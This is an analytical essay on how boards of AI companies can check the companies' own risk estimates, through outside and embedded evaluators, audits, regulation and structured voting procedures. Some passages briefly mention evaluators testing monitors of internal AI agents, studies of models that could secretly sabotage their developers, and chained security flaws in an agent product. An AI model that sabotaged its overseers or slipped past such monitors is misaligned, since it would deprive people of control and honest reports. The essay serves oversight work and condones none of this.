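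An evaluator can run its own tests instead of relying on the company's scores, but those tests can underestimate a model's capabilities. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, points out that AI companies run their models with far more computing power than the public can. With less computing power, an outside team may elicit less from a model, so a score below the company's could mean either that the company exaggerated or that the team tested poorly. A board that simply adopted the lower score could be less cautious than the company.

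Companies also choose which outside reviewers get access. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR lists 22 investigations, reviews and model evaluations on its site and marks 19 of them as partnerships. The other three had no company involvement, and all concern models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. When a company keeps its models private, METR usually needs the company's invitation to do more than a customer could.

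METR's published reviews are not a random sample of companies' assessments, because a company that expects a reviewer to find serious faults can decline to invite one or offer a less awkward topic. The published reviews would then make companies' assessments look more reliable than they are on average. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR examine one of the most sensitive questions it faces and publish an unwelcome conclusion about its threshold shortly before its shares went on sale. But that openness also makes Anthropic a poor guide to companies that have allowed nothing comparable.

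METR has accepted the company's conclusion in several cases so far. In October 2025 it reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage, the danger that a model deliberately undermines the people it works for, and agreed with the company's assessment after reading the unredacted text. It reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Including its reviews of the February and August risk reports, METR has reviewed four Anthropic documents in about a year. The absence of a catastrophe from these dangers so far doesn't show who was right, because both Anthropic and METR had said one was unlikely.

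## Who should produce a second set of numbers for the board?

METR was able to check Anthropic's estimates because Anthropic invited it in, and Anthropic decided which parts of METR's report the public could read. A board that wants its own evidence could also turn to auditors on the company's staff, other outside evaluators, or evaluators required by law. The board can compare these sources by asking who appoints them, who pays them, what they can see, who controls what they publish, and whether their findings reach the board without passing through management.

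The kind of evidence also matters, because a compliance audit checks whether a company did what it promised, while a fresh measurement tests the model again. Suppose a company promised to run five tests of biological knowledge before each release. An auditor can confirm that it ran all five. But if the testers did too little each time to elicit the model's abilities, the company will pass the audit and the board still won't know what the model can do.

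### Internal auditors who report to the board

Internal auditors work for the company they examine but report to its board, so they do not answer to the managers whose work they check. Listed companies and banks have used them for decades. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI company could do the same. A chief audit executive proposes what to examine, and the board approves the plan. The auditors have, in principle, unrestricted access to internal information. The board can therefore influence what they examine and receive their findings directly, which few outside arrangements allow.

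The weak point of internal auditors is their independence, because the company pays their salaries and some of them may hope to be promoted into the departments they audit. Jonas Schuett, whose earlier study Gomez and colleagues discuss, expected auditors to find it hard to stay independent at fast-moving companies run by their founders. A company can hire an outside firm to do the whole job. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining a chief audit executive on the staff with outside specialists for particular audits, because the company can then limit who sees its most sensitive material.

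Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), or how the company makes decisions. Only an audit of the model would give the board a second measurement of capability. Gomez and colleagues rate model audits as the most expensive kind and the quickest to go out of date, because people keep finding new ways to get harmful behaviour out of a model. Model audits also need specialists, who are scarce. If a company releases a major model every 110 days, the pace they cite, it will release about three between annual audits.

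Internal audit is therefore more likely to help a board decide how far to trust the company's number than to produce a second one. That can still be valuable. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic overlooked the contractor platforms where its biological-weapons filters were not running. An auditor who listed every place people could use the models and checked the filters on each might have found the gap without knowing any biology.

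European rules give companies a reason to set up such a function. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it must make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management works, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues note that the Code lets companies decide who does the assessment.

### Evaluators whom the company invites

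Most outside testing so far has happened by invitation. In its account of external testing, OpenAI writes that it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. The outside teams use their own methods, so they can produce new measurements to supplement the tests OpenAI runs under its own safety framework.

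An outside evaluator with good access to a model may still need the company's approval to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, all of which help with elicitation. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. Although METR disclosed this at the top of the post, readers cannot tell whether the approved text differs from METR's first draft. A board that wants to know would have to ask for the draft.

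Government institutes avoid the problem of who pays, but their estimates, like a company's, can be too low if testing stops too soon. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), working under a voluntary agreement, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's team first thought that attackers could not exploit the flaws. After more work, it combined them with another kind of attack and succeeded about half the time. Had the team stopped earlier, it would have reported that the flaws were harmless.

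Even a thorough test may not show how a model will behave in use. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the particular settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). A second set of numbers would also be uncertain, so the board should ask about the weaknesses of both sets.

### Seven questions about embedded assessments

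An outside team that tests a model over the internet learns little about how the company itself uses that model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should instead work inside the company, with access much like an employee's.

Evaluators have tried this a few times. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the systems that monitor its internal AI agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. METR and Redwood Research ran a similar exercise at OpenAI in July and August, each using one researcher, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not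 verified this. METR and Redwood also spent six days on site investigating the attack on Hugging Face.

From these pilots and from inspections in other industries, Charnock and colleagues derive seven questions that a company and its evaluators should settle beforehand.

| Question | Main options | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Any area of risk, including how the company uses AI internally | At least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the limits on those agents, and whether models behave as intended |
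| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents | From all three, with the access of an employee who does similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until they finish, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the company chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | On a schedule and after certain events, until they can be there continuously |
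| On what terms? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Both sides agree on all four before the work starts |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or the government | A senior employee first, then the board if a problem is serious or unresolved |

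A board learns less from a good report if the company chose when to commission it, and the report's findings go out of date as the company gives its AI agents new tools and permissions. American regulators keep at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant and a permanent presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Charnock and colleagues think AI now changes fast enough to justify a similar presence at AI companies.

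Charnock and colleagues want the company to grant access requests by default and to give the evaluator a specific reason whenever it refuses. The company could redact narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information from the published review, but not findings that merely look bad, and the evaluators would tell readers whether the redactions affect their conclusions. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a company stop publication. This might persuade more companies to take part, but readers would then see mostly favorable reviews. In their final recommendations, they say that evaluators should keep editorial control.

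The recommended minimum does not include measuring dangerous capabilities, which appears only in an appendix of possible extensions. This matters for an oversight board because a company could follow all the main recommendations and still be the only one to have tested whether its model can help a novice make a biological weapon.

The other gap is in how findings reach the board. The senior employee who receives them first could be Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who would then judge criticism of an assessment he had approved. The board would hear of a problem only if somebody considered it serious or unresolved, and Charnock and colleagues leave open what should count. The board might never hear that a test was somewhat too easy, although a trustee who reads that a risk is "low" needs to know that. Sending the board the full report on the day management gets it would solve most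 of this.

The case for embedding evaluators still rests largely on short pilots and comparisons with other industries. The pilots show that evaluators can find real flaws in a few weeks, but not whether a permanent team would stay independent or improve a board's decisions.

### What Anthropic set up after September

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026. The negotiations took some time. According to a Reuters report published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, but Anthropic later became more open.

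On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague. The six do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share details of the architecture, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

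Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. These are much better terms than METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol. But they may not cover all of METR's work at Anthropic, because Anthropic could still redact any non-public information from METR's study of research acceleration, published three weeks later.

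Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic can therefore block publication of the outside review most relevant to a board worried about those weapons. The company says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

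Anthropic also requires its evaluators to be independent, which it defines as holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR seems to qualify, since Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that it is funded by individuals, charitable foundations and public bodies such as the British AI Security Institute. Faculty, another planned evaluator, is less clearly independent. It belongs to Accenture, and Tom's Hardware reports that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing safeguards together. Faculty may do good technical work, but a board should not treat its evaluations as a disinterested second opinion.

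### OpenAI's first phase

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the announcement, which offers them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and discussions with staff.

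thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms for each. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards, and will choose its own priorities within that run. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of whether models behave as intended. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

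A board could learn a lot from all this about whether the company would catch a misbehaving model, but it will not get a second measurement of what the models can do in biology or automated research. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a longer assessment in early 2027, which may come closer to the board's work because Transluce would learn how test results inform release decisions.

Critics have focused on how these terms differ from Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of a team and chooses which employees the team may speak to. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety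 research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

Contact with staff matters because employees know things the documents leave out. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher over lunch that the company cut a test short. If OpenAI had not approved the engineer as a contact, Apollo would have to involve the company before discussing the remark properly with the engineer. Apollo could then publish the remark only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo verified it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse lightly.

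Employees may also be cautious. Two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and a spokesperson told CNBC that the three had broken the company's rules on handling sensitive information (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Whoever is right, an engineer deciding whether to mention the shortened test will probably remember the dismissals.

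OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the company has also agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because they are unfavourable. These are real concessions, and no law required the programme. But the lack of standards does not explain the limits very well, since Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier.

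### What the arrangements have in common

| Source | Who appoints | Who pays | Access | Who controls publication | Direct route to the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The company, ideally with the board's approval | The company | In principle unrestricted | The company | Yes |
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | METR's donors | The model and its reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the text | None announced |
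| METR's team at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Similar to Anthropic's risk staff, with exceptions | METR, apart from narrow redactions | None announced |
| Apollo's team at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | Agreed models, claims and staff | Apollo, apart from redactions and unconfirmed remarks | None announced |
| Proposal by Charnock and colleagues | The company, by agreement | Someone without significant commercial ties to it | Similar to an employee's | The evaluator, apart from narrow redactions | For serious or unresolved problems |

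The company chooses the evaluator in every outside arrangement in the table. A board with a budget could pick the evaluator itself and receive the full report directly, without waiting for a law. Anthropic's trust already has part of this power because it can request an outside review, and OpenAI's committee could insist on something similar before a launch.

### When the law requires an evaluator

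So far, laws have done more to require outside checks than to change who chooses the evaluators. The EU code comes closest to requiring a new measurement. Charnock and colleagues quote its rule that companies must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", but the companies still select them. The code also has exceptions, including one for companies that search early and find nobody qualified. That exception could matter while there are so few evaluators.

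Illinois's SB 315 (2026) requires large developers to hire a third party every year, mainly to audit their compliance with the law. One requirement is to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor could confirm that a company had published this description without testing a model. The audit would help a board that suspected the company of ignoring its own framework, but the board would still have to rely on the company's estimate of what the model can do.

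California's SB 53 requires developers to send a state agency, by default every three months, summaries of their own assessments of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Like the board, the state therefore has only the company's numbers.

Two other Californian bills, both introduced in 2025, deal with evaluators. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given the developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over harm. State approval would keep out the least competent certifiers. But if developers could choose among several approved bodies, a lenient one might attract the most business, much as polluting factories in Gujarat could choose a lenient auditor. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let people report an auditor's misconduct. Enrolment would make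 bad auditors easier to identify, but would not in itself give auditors access to a model.

In its stress tests, the Federal Reserve produces its own estimate of a bank's losses, whether or not the bank wants one. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute could perhaps do the same for AI if a law gave them the right to test models before release. The state would then appoint and pay the evaluators. The law would also have to require that the results go to the company's board, since a regulator might otherwise share them only with management.

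In the White House accord of September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reports. The pledge has no legal force, and its wording allows either a compliance audit or a fresh measurement. The accord may still have some influence, because companies now cite it. OpenAI presented its November programme as support for its commitments under the accord, and thezvi worries that this replaces Altman's stronger promise with a weaker one.

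### Security and trade secrets

Companies fear that outsiders will leak what they see or take what they learn to a competitor. These concerns are serious, since stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or details of its safeguards could help criminals as well as rivals. But working inside the company may be safer than testing remotely, because remote evaluators need login details to reach the model, and thieves often use stolen login details to break into organisations. In the OpenAI pilot, someone accompanied the evaluators on site and their computers never left the premises.

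What people know is harder to control. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator may work for a competitor, and point out that the company's own employees can often join a competitor immediately. An evaluator under such a rule might therefore be less of a risk than a departing engineer. The rule would also make it harder to recruit evaluators, who have few other places to use their skills.

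Lawyers may also worry about putting candid findings in writing. In 2020 an American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI company could be ordered to hand over a candid report about itself. As long as embedding is voluntary, only the companies that commission candid reports take on this risk, which is one of the better arguments for making embedding compulsory.

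### Too few evaluators

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports him. The team had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, so it delegated much of the reading to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

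Six people can still learn a good deal by sampling. Suppose a company has 1,000 incident records, and 20 of them show the same weakness in its monitoring. If the evaluators read 150 at random, they have a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 20. But if only one record shows something disastrous, their chance of finding it is 15%. A small team can therefore give a board reasonable assurance about common failures but very little about rare ones. Because the sample must be random, the evaluators also need the full list of records, not a selection the company has chosen.

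### Capture by repeated business

Evaluators who depend on a company for repeat work may go easy on it, and most have no settled source of funding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" Even an organisation that takes no fees, such as METR, can become dependent on a company, because it needs access to the most advanced models to do the work its donors support, and the company can end that access.

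Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest. They also suggest that evaluators' organisations rotate staff and have colleagues who do not work inside the company review the findings. A multi-year contract that only the board could end would more directly address evaluators' fear of losing access. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a central fund, which worked in Gujarat, would go further. But only a handful of organisations are qualified, so the same evaluators would still work repeatedly with the same few companies.

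### Several reviewers, one set of data

Three reviewers who all start from the company's data, as METR largely did in its study of acceleration, would give a board little more than one estimate.

The size of the problem depends on how much of the error comes from the data. Let the company's estimate have an error variance of 1, of which 0.6 comes from its data and 0.4 from its analysis. Three reviewers each analyse the same data equally well and independently. The average of all four estimates has a variance of

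0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7

and no number of further reviewers could bring it below 0.6. Now suppose the board instead hires one evaluator who runs new tests, with an independent error that also has a variance of 1. Averaging that result with the company's gives a variance of

(1 + 1)/4 = 0.5

so one fresh measurement does more for accuracy than any number of reviews. Even if its variance were 1.5, the best weighting of the two would match an unlimited number of reviewers.

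Reviewers can notice problems that the formula leaves out, such as a survey with too few people or a report that omits a whole platform. A board that can afford only one outsider might therefore choose a reviewer if it doubts the company's reasoning, or an evaluator to run new tests if it doubts the score.

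## How can a board's own procedure keep one number from deciding the matter?

A board can change how its members form and record their opinions even if all the board's evidence comes from the company. Psychologists have tested some of the methods below in experiments, and other committees already use some of them. The methods can keep the company's figure from displacing what members already know, though they can't supply information that members lack. Some also record how far the figure changed members' opinions.

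### Writing an estimate first

The simplest method is for members to write down their own estimates before they see the company's. The board's secretary sends each member a precisely worded question and raw material such as release dates, public test scores and the last outside review. Members reply privately with an estimate, a range and a sentence or two of reasons. The secretary sends out the company's report only after they have replied.

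Having members write down their own estimates before they see the company's figure helps mainly against anchoring, because the figure cannot influence an estimate that is already written. It also lets the board see how much weight each member gives the company. If a member writes that research is going 2.5 times as fast as before, reads the company's figure of 1.7 and changes her estimate to 1.9, she has moved 0.6 of the 0.8 between the two figures, which means she gave the company's figure a weight of 75%. That doesn't show whether she was anchored or sensibly deferring, but the chair can ask her why she moved so far.

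Some established methods of collecting expert judgement start with private estimates. Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* describes one called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts first study a problem separately and give a private estimate. They then get feedback on the group's estimates, discuss the problem, and give a second estimate anonymously. The evidence that this would keep a company's figure from deciding a board's judgement is indirect, because most tests of such methods use panels that have not seen an authoritative estimate.

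First estimates are also less independent than they look. A trustee who read "very low" in February will probably remember it when she writes her own estimate in August. A member who has written down a number may also defend it, which is why Stockton preferred to collect Bank of England members' figures at the end of their discussion. Keeping estimates anonymous reduces the pressure on members to defend them.

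### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Panel members answer a questionnaire anonymously, and a facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers. Members then revise their answers, usually over two or three rounds, and the average of the last round becomes the panel's estimate. Because nobody knows who wrote what, a senior or confident member has less influence, and people can change their minds without embarrassment.

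Rowe and Wright's *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001) counted five studies in which Delphi panels did better than ordinary meetings, one in which they did worse and one tie. Compared with averaging the estimates of people who never interact, Delphi did better in twelve studies, worse in two and tied in two. These counts don't show how large the gains were. An earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured methods, so a board that has to meet anyway could talk between its anonymous rounds without obviously losing accuracy.

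The kind of feedback a facilitator gives can affect whether panellists' revisions make them more accurate. In one of their own experiments, Rowe and Wright gave some panellists the group's average, some only the other members' reasons, and some no feedback at all. Those given reasons were the least inclined to change their forecasts, but when they did, they tended to move towards the right answer. The others made larger changes that did not tend to make them more accurate. If a board's secretary tells members only that most of them chose "low", that count may simply become another number for them to follow.

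Delphi would probably work less well on a board than these results suggest. Anonymity is hard to keep among seven members, and Christiano's colleagues on OpenAI's committee could probably recognise his comments about elicitation. Many of the studies used students, some of whom were asked for facts such as the diameter of Jupiter, so they are weak evidence about experts. Panellists also tend to agree more with each round, whether or not they become more accurate. In one study, accuracy rose until the third round and then fell. Rowe and Wright advise against adding rounds to force a consensus when members have good reasons to disagree.

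### Listing reasons the figure may be wrong

Another method is to have members write down why the company's figure may be wrong before they give their own estimates. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested this on 60 German car mechanics and dealers. An experimenter drove up in a ten-year-old Opel and asked what it was worth, mentioning that he had thought of either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. He told half of them that a friend thought the low price was too low or the high price too high, and asked them for arguments against the price he had mentioned.

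| | Average estimate after hearing 5,000 marks | Average estimate after hearing 2,800 marks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments requested | 3,563 | 2,520 | 1,043 |
| Arguments against the price requested | 3,130 | 2,783 | 347 |

The gap fell from 47% of the difference between the two prices to 16%. That is a large improvement among people who had the car in front of them and mostly had more than ten years in the trade. But the friend's opinion was itself a second, opposing view, which may account for part of the effect.

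A second experiment, with 31 students, weakens the case for the method. The researchers first asked whether Helmut Kohl's chance of winning the next German election was above or below a given figure, either 20% or 80%, and then asked for an estimate. They asked a similar question about the opposition leader. Students who listed reasons for an event gave higher estimates, and those who listed reasons against it gave lower ones. But listing reasons did not reliably shrink the gap between the estimates of students who had seen 20% and those who had seen 80%. It seems to have moved estimates in the direction of the reasons, in addition to any effect of the anchor.

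If the two effects add up, listing equally good reasons on both sides would not reduce the anchor's effect. The board would have to decide whether it is more worried about underestimating the danger or overestimating it. When the number comes from a company that gains from a low estimate, listing reasons why the danger could be greater is easier to defend, but it will raise members' estimates even when the company is right. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that people can correct for an influence that did not exist.

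Simply telling directors about anchoring is unlikely to help. The same paper reports that earlier researchers warned people about the bias and which way it would push them, but the warning did not reduce the effect.

### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

Boards can also ask one member to argue against the company's conclusion. Charles Schwenk combined the research on such devil's advocates in 1990. He found that people who heard one made better judgements than people who did not, according to a summary by De Dreu and Weingart (2003). So an assigned critic is probably better than none for a board whose members all agree.

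The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues asked whether an assigned critic is as effective as a sincere one. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant discussed how much compensation to award in a case. Two other people agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In some groups, another person argued for a high award, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The researchers had written all the arguments in advance, so both kinds of critic made the same ones. Participants who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for their own position, while those who faced real dissent thought more widely.

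In another experiment, published in 2001, Nemeth and her colleagues measured the number and quality of solutions people produced. Real dissent worked better than three kinds of devil's advocate, including one known to believe his argument. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people cannot properly argue with someone who is pretending.

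*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports similar evidence from 201 employees and managers, who worked in groups of three. The study examined whether they looked mainly for information that supported the option they already favoured. Real disagreement within the group prevented this better than a devil's advocate did.

Disagreement can help even when every member starts out wrong. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, gave 116 three-person groups a choice among four job candidates and divided the facts so that no member could identify the best candidate alone. When all three members first preferred the same wrong candidate, 7% of the groups ended up choosing the right one. When they preferred different wrong candidates, 26% did. When they disagreed and one of them already favoured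 the right candidate, 62% did. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average instead of 15, and brought up more of the facts.

The rise from 7% to 26% is barely statistically significant, and Stasser and Titus looked for the same effect in 1985 and did not find it. The gain came from members sharing facts that only one of them had, and members of a board that relies on the company's briefings have few such facts to share.

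A board could use sealed estimates to find out who disagrees, and ask the member furthest from the company's figure to speak first. If nobody disagrees, the board can assign a devil's advocate, which may also help when somebody does. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups became less inclined to keep putting money into a losing course when their members disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate. But a board can't find a dissenter through any procedure if whoever appoints its members has chosen people who think alike.

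### A staff of the board's own

Most of these methods take time, and directors and trustees usually have other jobs. One or two analysts who answer to the board could read the full risk report, repeat its main calculation with a different baseline, and list what it leaves out. They could also write the questions that board members answer, so that the company no longer decides what its own number measures.

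The best evidence that a board benefits from having its own staff is that Reserve Bank presidents, who have their own economists, improved on the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts of growth and unemployment, though they differ from governors in other ways too. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, describes a case closer to AI, the ethics board of the police equipment maker Axon. An outside group, the Policing Project, organised the board's meetings, did research and drafted its reports. Despite this support, Axon announced plans for taser-carrying drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of its eleven members resigned.

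A small staff's estimate may itself become the number everybody follows, and analysts who hope to work for the company one day may be reluctant to offend it. The company could also cut the staff's budget after an unwelcome report. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, pays for its Oversight Board through a trust that it funds several years in advance. Schuett and colleagues prefer such indirect funding because it gives the company less leverage. That board's budget is $20 million a year, far more than a few analysts would cost.

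### Keeping individual views and scores

A board that publishes only a joint conclusion lets members agree without having formed a view. Publishing each member's judgement, as the Bank of England now does in short statements, gives members a reason to form one and shows readers whether seven people supported a "low" rating or four. But members may write what is safe to publish, especially when a director's doubts could affect the share price. The Federal Reserve waits ten years before it releases individual forecasts with names. An AI company's board could similarly record its members' views immediately and publish them after a year or two.

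Individual estimates become more useful if somebody later checks them. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of

(p − x)²

where p is the probability a member gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A member who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

A board can test its members' judgment without waiting for a catastrophe by scoring their predictions on smaller questions that will soon be settled. Members might predict whether the company will fix a flaw by the date it promised, or whether an outside reviewer will dispute the rating. The company's safety team should make predictions on the same questions, because its score would help the board decide how far to defer to it.

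It takes many questions to distinguish good forecasters from lucky ones by their scores. Suppose that each event has an 80% chance of happening, independently of the others, and that one member always says 80% while another always says 60%. After 20 questions, there is about a one in five chance that the better forecaster does not have the better score, and it takes roughly 64 questions before her expected lead is twice its margin of error. Some methods give more weight to experts who have scored well on test questions, but Rowe and Wright recommend equal weights, and a board with a short record has little basis for unequal ones.

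### Deciding in advance what is enough

Before it sees the evidence, a board can agree on how sure it must be to act. Members who choose the standard afterwards can always find one that the evidence meets.

Suppose a board's members consider it three times as bad to miss a crossed threshold as to demand unnecessary safeguards. If p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, the expected loss is 3p from doing nothing and 1 − p from acting. Acting is better when 3p is larger than 1 − p, or when p is above 25%. A report that concludes "probably not crossed" would then not be enough to justify doing nothing, because "probably not" can mean a 40% chance that the model has crossed the threshold.

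Lasting rules of this kind are hard to write. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying evaluations in advance because its best tests kept changing, but a board can fix how confident it needs to be without fixing which tests it will use. A member who wants a release could also understate her estimate, writing 20% when she believes 40%. Using the median of the members' answers limits how much any one of them can shift the result this way. There is little direct evidence on whether such rules improve expert boards' decisions.

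### What people have proposed for AI companies

Proposals for AI boards have concentrated on powers, membership and money. Schuett and colleagues review options for who should sit on an ethics board, how it should vote, whether its decisions should bind the company, and what resources it needs. They point out that apparent formalities can matter. A board that needs too large a majority may often fail to act, and one that can meet only when the company asks cannot respond to an emergency.

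They also recognise the problem of relying on the company's evidence, since a company might withhold information, deliver it late, or bury it in a long document. They advise boards to combine several sources and cross-check what matters most, and suggest that a board might also build relationships with a few trusted employees. But their options do not include sealed estimates or Delphi rounds, and they do not discuss the order in which members see the evidence.

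In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, two members of Meta's Oversight Board, draw on its experience of ruling on disputed posts. They recommend that AI companies set up bodies with irrevocable funding, members whom the company cannot dismiss for unwelcome decisions, and standards that it cannot change for convenience. These bodies would publish their decisions with reasons, and the company would have to respond in public. The Oversight Board has issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations at least partly.

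Yoshino and Lemos have an interest in presenting their board as a model, but publishing reasons would help. A board that had to explain why it agreed with a "low" rating could not easily just repeat the company's summary. Yoshino and Lemos criticise Anthropic's trust for working in "near-total opacity". The comparison is weaker on evidence, because members of the Oversight Board can read a disputed post for themselves, while a trustee cannot tell what a model can do by looking at it.

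In published descriptions of their boards' work, OpenAI and Anthropic mention briefings, reports and approvals, but no sealed estimates, Delphi rounds or scored forecasts by members. The boards may use some of these methods privately. Anthropic's capability thresholds are close to a decision rule set in advance, although the company's executives propose the wording. The figures Christiano published when he joined OpenAI's committee were also something like a first estimate.

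### An illustration: has research sped up twofold?

In this invented example, a seven-member board must judge whether AI research acceleration has passed twofold, the level at which an AI company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. The board has already agreed to treat the threshold as crossed if the median member thinks there is more than a 25% chance that it has been.

1. The secretary sends out the question with public test scores and release dates. Each member returns a sealed probability.
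2. Members read the company's report, which puts the acceleration at 1.7, and revise privately.
3. They read an outside evaluator's report, which puts it at 2.0 with a range of 1.5 to 2.7. It says the company left out its newest unreleased models. Members revise again.
4. The secretary circulates everyone's reasons without names. The board meets, and the member furthest from the company's view speaks first.
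5. Members give a final probability and write down their main reason.

| Member | Sealed | After company's report | After outside report | Final | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% | 30% | 25% | The tests favour tasks with answers that are easy to check |
| B | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% | Waiting for experiments still limits progress |
| C | 20% | 15% | 35% | 35% | Progress in the comparison period was unusually slow |
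| D | 30% | 20% | 40% | 40% | Both reports rely on the company's data |
| E | 35% | 25% | 40% | 40% | Much of the evaluator's range is above 2 |
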